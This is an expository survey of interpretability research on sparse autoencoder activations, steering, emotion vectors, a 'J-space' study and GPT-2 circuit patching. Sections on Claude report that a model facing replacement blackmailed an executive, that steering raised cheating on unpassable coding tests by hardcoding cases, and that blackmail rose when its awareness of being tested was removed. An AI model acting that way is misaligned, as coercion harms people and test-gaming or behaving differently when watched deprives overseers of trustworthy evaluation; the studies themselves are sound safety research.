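The classic SAE training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which pushes activations towards zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training could shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors very long. Developers therefore usually fix every decoder vector at length 1. An activation of 5 then moves the residual vector by exactly 5, so the activations of different features share a unit, unlike those of neurons in a gated MLP. Where decoder lengths vary, multiplying each activation by the length of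 its decoder vector restores a common unit.

The penalty also makes SAEs underestimate activations, an error called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature of true size s is present and its decoder vector has length 1. The SAE's loss is then (s − f)² + λf, where f is the activation. The loss is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, a feature of size 33 gets an activation of 32, one of size 1.1 gets 0.1, and one of size 0.8 gets zero. Shrinkage has raised the ratio of the first two from 30 to 320.

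Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation. In their tests, this removed the shrinkage that the penalty causes in feature activations. Scaling up an ordinary SAE's activations after training may not be enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

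### Long vectors produce large activations

An SAE activation also grows with the length of the residual vector. If the vector doubles in length without changing direction, each dot product wᵢ · x doubles, but normalisation gives the next block the same input. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that many SAE features therefore respond to long vectors rather than to any content.

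One SAE design scores each feature by |x|ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) instead of the dot product, with the exponent a learned during training. An exponent of 1 gives the usual dot product and 0 gives cosine similarity. For an SAE on Qwen3-8B, the learned exponent was about 0.26, so doubling a vector's length raises the score by only about 20%. The two designs reconstructed the activations equally well overall, but on eight classification tasks, the best single feature averaged 80.8% accuracy with the new score and 66.7% with the dot product.

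The ordinary SAE did better on sentiment, however. Naihin and Stambler also go too far in calling length a quantity the model does not read, because length determines how much later updates can turn the vector. Their results still show that a strong activation may partly reflect a long vector, so comparisons across tokens should account for length.

### Ten features for ten names

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared the selectivity of some features' responses with the size of their effect on the output. The study had five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, intervening on them, repeating the tests on altered prompts, and testing the features as monitors. It used GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

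Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual vector at the last token in layer 9, using 2,000 prompts built from 16 names. For each name, Munigety compared each feature's mean activation when the name was the correct answer with its mean when the name was the repeated one. Every name had at least one feature that averaged 30 to 52 in the first case and 0 to 7 in the second. Munigety used the ten features with the largest differences, each for a different name, in the next tests.

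The selectivity ratio is the first mean divided by the second, measured over prompts that vary the place, object, word order and second name. To measure causal effect, Munigety used prompts where the feature's name was the answer, ablated each feature at the last token, and recorded how far the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell. Without ablation, this difference was about 3.8.

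| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Ablating one feature hardly changed the results for other names, so the features do have specific effects. But features with higher selectivity ratios tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). The feature for Sid, with a ratio of 321:1, had less than a third of the effect of the feature for Jane, with a ratio of 19:1. Ranking the features by selectivity would have put two of the three with the weakest effects at the top.

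Ten features are too few to establish that selective features generally have less effect. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation, about −0.88 to 0.10, includes zero. The correlation is negative only because of Sid's, Eve's and Adam's features. Among the other seven, it is about 0.49. Dan's feature, the least selective of the ten, had a smaller effect than Adam's, which contradicts Munigety's statement that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects.

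The measured effects are not very stable either. Munigety first gives the effect of Sid's feature on the original kind of prompt as 0.34, then as 0.85 in a later stage. Changing only that entry in the table would bring the correlation to about −0.09, though other features' effects also differ between the two measurements.

A very high ratio may also be a poor measure of the feature's strength. If a feature averages 32 on one set of prompts and 0.1 on the other, its ratio is 320, but raising the 0.1 to 1 would cut the ratio to 32. The SAE's training included a sparsity penalty, which can push small activations close to zero and inflate such ratios.

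Ablating the 15 most selective features together lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to reach the answer. That is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks, because for any given prompt most of the 15 features concern names other than the answer. Ablating several features for the same name would test redundancy better.

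### When a larger change has a smaller effect

If decoder vectors have length 1, a feature's activation determines how far ablation moves the residual vector. The effect on the output also depends on how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. For a small change, the effect is approximately the dot product of the change and the output's gradient with respect to the residual vector. A change of length 4 along a direction with a gradient of 0.01 shifts the output by about 0.04, while a change of length 1 along a direction with a gradient of 0.5 shifts it by about 0.5.

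In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma 2 9B. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. They ranked features by how closely each one's activations tracked the model's answers. Ablating the top feature moved the activations four times as far as ablating the 23rd-ranked feature, but it barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

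The broader comparison covered four model-SAE pairs. Gradient-based predictions had the correct direction for an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to the features' activations at the last token, were correct in 17–35%. Part of this gap arises because many features never fire at the last token, so the probe predicts no effect for them, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong.

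They also checked which method ranked the most effective steering feature first. The gradient did so in 16 of 28 comparisons, the activation statistic in three and the probe in one. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. When they steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's predictions were usually off by more than half.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows that a feature's effect on the output depends on the direction of its contribution. It splits each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which the activations vary most and a part perpendicular to it. Ablating the 50 GPT-2 features with the largest effects one at a time increases the loss by a total of 4.83. Removing only the perpendicular parts gives a total of 4.71, and removing only the parts along the dominant direction gives 0.06. In Llama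 3.1 8B, the perpendicular parts account for a smaller share, 0.59 out of 0.83.

### Features that detect and features that act

A feature can respond to one thing and promote another because its encoder and decoder vectors are separate weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed a score for each role.

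Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector favours most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, after the final normalisation. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and calculate

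(1 − r/V) · p,

where r is its rank, V the size of the vocabulary and p its probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unaltered run.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were usually low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

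One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write coherently about a girl's hair. Even the rare features with two high scores can behave unexpectedly, such as one that fires on "contact" but made the model write "lenses".

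The input score only measures whether a feature fires on the same words that it promotes, so a feature can score zero and still detect something. For example, a feature that fires on "she brushed her" and promotes "hair" would score zero even if it detected that context perfectly. The results therefore show that features rarely promote the words they respond to, which is a narrower claim than saying that features either detect inputs or affect the output.

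#### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and steered with the rest. At the strictest threshold, the average number of target tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing random features did not produce a similar increase. However, the targets are the same 20 tokens that the output score uses, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

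AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test because it scores whether the generated text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows are from AxBench's previously published results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
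| SAE features, no filter, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, no filter, published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores, but the gain over their own unfiltered run was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly, so the remaining concepts may be easier than the full set AxBench used to test other methods. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked about twice as well.

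Later studies support choosing features by their effects, but not necessarily by this score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token worked better than this score on three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to predict which features would steer well from descriptions of what activates them and what they do. On Gemma 2 2B, this method beat Arad and colleagues' filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, which implies that their filter did slightly worse than none.

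### Activation and causal importance in parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input x with a vector v, then multiplies a second vector u by the result. The researchers record two numbers for each subcomponent at every token.

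A subcomponent's activation is |u| (v · x). Multiplying by the length of u puts subcomponents on a common scale, as fixing the decoder length does for SAE features. Its causal importance is a number from 0 to 1 that a separate network learns to predict. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output, even along with any other subcomponents whose importance is 0. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues test this with random combinations of removals and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

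When the method was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use had an importance above zero on an average token.

One subcomponent in the second layer activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but its causal importance is high mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there". For example, activation and importance are both high in "it was announced that", while in "he was excited" the activation is high but the importance is usually low.

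The difference comes from how attention works. This subcomponent helps form the query, and it affects an attention score only through terms of the form

query activation × interaction strength × key activation.

If the query activation is 5 and the interaction strength is 2, a key activation of 3 adds 30 to the score, and a key activation of 0 adds nothing. Two key subcomponents interact strongly with this query, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". If neither word has appeared, even a large query activation adds little to the score. The mechanism is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

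Causal importance is an estimate and can be wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with an importance above zero and removed the rest, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Longer searches for damaging combinations also found some that changed the output drastically. Some subcomponents rated unimportant must therefore matter, at least together.

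### Where strong activations are useful

As with neurons, activation size is a better guide to a feature's effect on the output when researchers compare the same feature on different texts than when they compare different features, because different features write in different directions.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features that fire on one word with control features whose mean activations were within a factor of two of theirs. This is fairer than comparing a huge outlier dimension with a random ordinary one. In 178 of the 208 layers tested across several models and SAEs, ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit for its word more than ablating a control did. The difference appeared even in the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so activation size alone does not explain it.

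A lower logit does not necessarily change what the model predicts. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word stayed within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases, compared with about 70% in Gemma 2 2B.

Strong activations can also help researchers choose which features to test. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, started with the five strongest features at each token in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together, and dropped any that fired on more than 1% of ordinary text. Suppressing the resulting group for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer "Abuja" when asked about China's capital.

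Swaps between countries succeeded 96% of the time, but swaps between verbs only 48%. Using the single most influential feature instead of a group lowered the success rate for countries to 83%. Deng and colleagues used activation size only as a first filter, then chose the final groups partly by ablating them. They did not test whether features with smaller activations would have worked as well. The features they dropped for firing too often also mattered, because ablating them made the output incoherent.

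A feature can be useful for detection even if the model never uses it, because a monitor only has to fire when something is present and not otherwise. Each of Munigety's ten name features perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts without that name. They still separated them after Munigety reworded the prompts, although the average effect of ablating the features fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The feature for the name Sid kept firing, but the effect of ablating it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

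The detection test was easy, however, because the negative prompts did not contain the name, so a text search would have done equally well. A harder test would use prompts that contain the name but have a different answer. Other features responded most strongly to names absent from the training prompts, so a monitor built from the original ten features would have missed the best detectors.

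## Reading reasoning or emotion from how strongly a feature is active

It is easy to check whether a feature labelled "Sid" fires on the name Sid, but harder to check a label such as "reasoning" or "desperation", because texts that involve reasoning or desperation also share vocabulary, tone and subject matter. Three studies published in 2026 examined claims of this kind about reasoning, emotion and the concepts a model can put into words.

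### Features that fire on reasoning text

Many recent models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer a question. Several research groups have searched for SAE features that are much more active on these passages than on other text, and have called them reasoning features. But the passages also use words such as "wait", "but" and "let" unusually often, so this search would also select a feature that detected only "wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the wording.

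Ma and colleagues began with the usual search. They took worked solutions to maths problems, answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, and ordinary web text, and cut all of it into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every piece, then compared reasoning text with web text using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / standard deviation within the groups.

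If a feature averages 60 on reasoning text and 40 on web text, with a standard deviation of 20 in each, d is 1. The scale used to measure activation does not affect d. The two sets of activations still overlap considerably when d is 1. If they follow bell curves, a random piece of web text will activate the feature more strongly than a random piece of reasoning text about 24% of the time.

The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. In the 14 main combinations, the average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

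#### Inserting tokens and rewriting passages

For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried three single tokens, two pairs, one group of three, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. The average rise in activation ranged from d = 0.521 to d = 1.471, depending on the combination. By this measure, a few inserted tokens often raised the features' activation about as much as real reasoning text did.

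Of the 1,400 cases in the main combinations, 44% showed a rise of at least 0.8, and 26% showed no noticeable rise. Ma and colleagues' headline result is that 45–90% of the features in each combination respond to inserted tokens, but this includes rises as small as 0.2. They also used each feature's strongest response to any kind of insertion, which makes a positive result more likely.

The features that did not respond to inserted tokens might still track reasoning. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each main combination, 248 in all, and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects and write counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half of its highest value on reasoning text. Others reworded the passages that had activated the feature most strongly. These had to keep the reasoning and bring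 the activation below 5% of that highest value.

None of the 248 features passed. Many of them fired on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", even when no reasoning followed.

The rewrites are the more informative half of this test because they keep the reasoning the same. If a feature loses 95% of its activation when only the wording changes, it cannot be tracking the reasoning alone. However, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final judgement, so the test might reject almost any label. Running it on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one for a particular city, would show how often it rejects a correct label.

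Ma and colleagues also explain how the SAE's sparsity penalty could favour wording over reasoning. Suppose reasoning text adds two components, each of length 5. The first lies along a single direction, for the word "wait". The second is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, because the same argument can take many forms, so each direction receives only 0.5. With a weight of 2, the penalty lowers every activation by 1 and sets any below 1 to zero. The feature for "wait" keeps an activation of 4, while the other 100 features drop to zero. The proof covers an idealised SAE whose features match these directions exactly, so it does not show that the problem arises in practice.

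#### Steering with the candidate features

In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues took the three top-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and added each to the residual stream at twice its highest activation. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
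| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved the model's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they play no part in reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and steering probably disrupted the model generally. Ma and colleagues treat steering as a supplementary check. They point out that steering with a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then reconsider its answer, even if the feature doesn't represent reconsideration.

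#### What a defender of reasoning features can reply

Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in activation suggests a hypothesis about a feature, which then needs further tests. They do not conclude that SAEs fail to represent reasoning. One could reply that reasoning may be spread over many features, each partly tied to wording, and that requiring a single feature to be completely unaffected by wording is too strict. The features may also be useful whatever they represent, since earlier studies made models reason longer by steering with them.

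These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them gives up the original label. The activations support the claim that a feature is more active on worked solutions than on web text, but they don't show that reasoning is the cause, because the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. A better comparison would vary reasoning and wording separately, by including both real arguments written in plain prose and step-by-step phrases with no argument behind them. Researchers could then ablate a group of features that passed this test while the model solved new problems, and check whether performance dropped more than when they ablated equally active features that failed.

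### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's study of emotion relied more on matched texts and interventions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "hostile" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that way, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the residual vectors in each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged over the stories for each emotion. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the mean across all emotions, then removed the directions along which residual vectors vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

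Subtracting the mean cancels anything that is equally large in every story, including an outlier dimension with a constant value. The strength of an emotion in a new text is then the projection of the residual vector onto that emotion's vector.

The researchers checked that this strength follows meaning as well as vocabulary. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams turns a safe amount into a dangerous one. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. Only one digit differs between the two messages, so word choice cannot explain the stronger activation.

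#### Whose emotion the vector represents

Researchers cannot tell from a strong activation whose emotion the model is representing. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant that discovers that an executive who is about to restrict its access is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became much more active on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. The desperation in that email is the executive's, not Alex's. The vector was also active later, while the model was working out how to blackmail the executive.

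Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant. These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. In conversations, a second set of vectors, nearly perpendicular to the first, represents the emotion of whoever is not speaking.

They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the constructed dialogues, so its accuracy on them alone would have been misleading.

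A high "desperate" activation is therefore good evidence that the concept of desperation is relevant at that point in the text. It does not show that the assistant is in a desperate state. Showing that would require evidence about whose emotion the model is representing and what effect the representation has.

#### Preferences

To study preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activation of the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity correlated at 0.71 with the activity's rating, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

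These correlations could arise without the vectors affecting any choice, since pleasant activities might activate "blissful" and separately be the ones the model has learned to prefer. To test this, the researchers added emotion vectors to the words of half the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activation and the ratings predicted the effect of steering with it very well (r = 0.85). Munigety found a much weaker match between observation and intervention for name features.

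The vectors in this experiment were half as long as a typical residual vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns the residual vector by about 27 degrees, which may be far more than the description of an activity normally turns it.

#### Blackmail and cheating on tests

The experiments on harmful behaviour used much weaker steering. Adding a perpendicular vector 5% as long as a typical residual vector turns the residual vector by only about 3 degrees. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail in a version of the email scenario where Alex is about to be replaced.

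| Vector | Subtracted at 5% | No steering | Added at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases, about 5% of the time when they subtracted "desperate" at 10% strength and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated but its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion, so a reader would have missed the influence.

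General disruption cannot explain these results, because different vectors had opposite effects. A stronger emotion did not always produce more of the behaviour, though. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of 2.5% and then declined. At high strengths, the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and did not count as blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

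Researchers would need a different intervention to show that "desperate" caused the 22% blackmail rate without steering. They could set the vector's activation in unsteered runs to its level in a similar but harmless scenario, then compare the result with that of an equally large change along another emotion's vector. Subtracting a fixed amount, as in the table, may push the activation below any level that ordinary text produces.

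Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing an emotion and that depend on representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. The evidence supports the claim that the model has functional emotions, but more precise steering would still not settle whether it feels anything.

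### A small component that affects what a model can report

The blackmail experiments used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed too much awareness of being tested to blackmail anyone. A later Anthropic study looked for this kind of unspoken awareness in the model's activations. The study is a good test of how informative magnitude is, because the representations it identifies make up only a small part of those activations.

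*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes its central idea from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have a set of representations that works similarly.

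They began with the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For a layer ℓ, they computed how a small change in the residual vector h at one token position t changes the final residual vector at that position and every later position t′, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They approximate each activation by a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the set of all such sums the J-space.

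#### How large the J-space component is

The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from the model's activations on requests such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. The J-space component made up a median of 6–7% of these vectors' variance. Variance depends on squared length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector, but a researcher who kept only the largest components would probably discard it.

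To find out what this component does, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept vector into its J-space part and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced one of these parts in the representation of its choice, say soccer, with the corresponding part for another item, such as rugby. They rescaled the changes to the same length so that neither part would have a larger effect just because of its size.

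The researchers ran a similar experiment on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model has to get from webs to spiders and then to eight. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to six. For the larger test, they built vectors for the intermediate concepts from other prompts and split them as before. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

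| Test | J-space part replaced | Remainder replaced | Remainder replaced, J-space held at its normal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new item is among the model's five most likely answers | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer changes to fit the new intermediate step | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column is an especially useful control because it holds the J-space at its normal values. Otherwise, replacing the remainder early in the model could change the J-space later. Under this control, replacing the remainder had almost no effect, even though the remainder contains most of the variance.

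The naming test gave the two parts equal lengths, which made the J-space part about four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The test therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its length, and the gap between the two parts would probably be smaller at their natural sizes. A strong effect on what the model names is also partly built in, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space directions for their average effect on the model's words. The results for intermediate steps are more surprising, because the model never writes "spider". Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than replacing the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to reach the answer, and it counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained something of the answer, "eight".

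#### When a represented concept has no effect on the task

The presence of a concept in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages with several tasks, and the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often across the tasks. When they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

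Activation logs would look much the same for all these tasks. They are evidence that the model represents the passage's language as "Spanish", but not that this representation guides what it writes next. Making the same replacement in each task is the control that tests whether it does.

Strength had some predictive value across concepts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sentences such as "the capital of France is". The replacement worked best where the original concept's direction was well aligned with the residual vector. It worked reliably for countries but poorly for numbers, possibly because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the lens does not find.

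The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across many layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that written steps can replace some intermediate results that a model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

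#### Awareness of being tested

When Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words and about 25 related ones. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it resorted to blackmail in 13 runs, up from none of 180.

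This is better evidence of unspoken awareness than the words' appearance in the J-space, because removing them changed what the model did. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The researchers compared these runs with ones in which they removed nothing. Removing the same number of unrelated but equally active directions would show how much of the increase came from general disruption.

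#### Reports of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked models to describe their own stream of consciousness. Removing the most active J-space directions in some middle layers made the descriptions more detached and mechanical, while random changes of the same size had little effect. But the same removal also made descriptions of another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news, more detached. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that the model has experiences of its own.

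The researchers compare the J-space with "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Some of their questions led to changes in the study while it was in progress. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

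Researchers can check some of a model's reports about itself by setting the internal state it reports on. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a concept they had chosen, such as "lightning", to the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the right concept in most trials. No comparable check exists for a report of feeling, because researchers have no independent way to set or measure what a model feels.

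## Patching and ablation on one task: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The strengths and weaknesses of causal tests are easiest to see on a simple, well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small almost always prefers "Mary", the indirect object, to "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this preference to a small group of attention heads. Later researchers have used the same task to study how far patching and ablation can mislead. Munigety's name features also come from this task.

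### The heads that choose the name

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues' explanation uses 26 of them, divided into seven classes. Researchers call such a set of components and the connections between them a circuit.

| Class of head | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | The first "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next token |
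| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | The second "John" | "went" | Produces the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
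| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Varies | Copies the name when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and its position in the opening clause. The position has the larger effect.

### One patching experiment, step by step

Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right name as the logit difference between the right and wrong names. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Taking the difference cancels anything that affects both names equally, such as a head that makes every name more likely.

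To find the heads that act on the logits directly, they tested each head in turn:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". Save the head's output at the last token.
3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, but only along the paths that reach the logits without passing through another head.
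4. Record the change in the logit difference, and average it over many sentences.

The sentence with three names has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the saved output lacks the information needed to choose between "Mary" and "John". If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the head was directly adding 1.0 to it, and if it rises to 4.5, the head was reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

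Only a few heads had large effects. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 greatly lowered the difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly raised it. Output lengths alone could not separate these two groups, because a vector that favours "Mary" can be as long as one that opposes it.

The experiment locates the heads but doesn't show what they do, so Wang and colleagues checked separately that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. When the team passed the vector for a name through each head's matrices, that name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

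### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers".

Someone who had run only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers contributed nothing, although they make the largest direct contributions to the right answer in the intact model. The patching experiment avoids this error because it keeps the other heads' outputs fixed.

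Backups also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. So the whole model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

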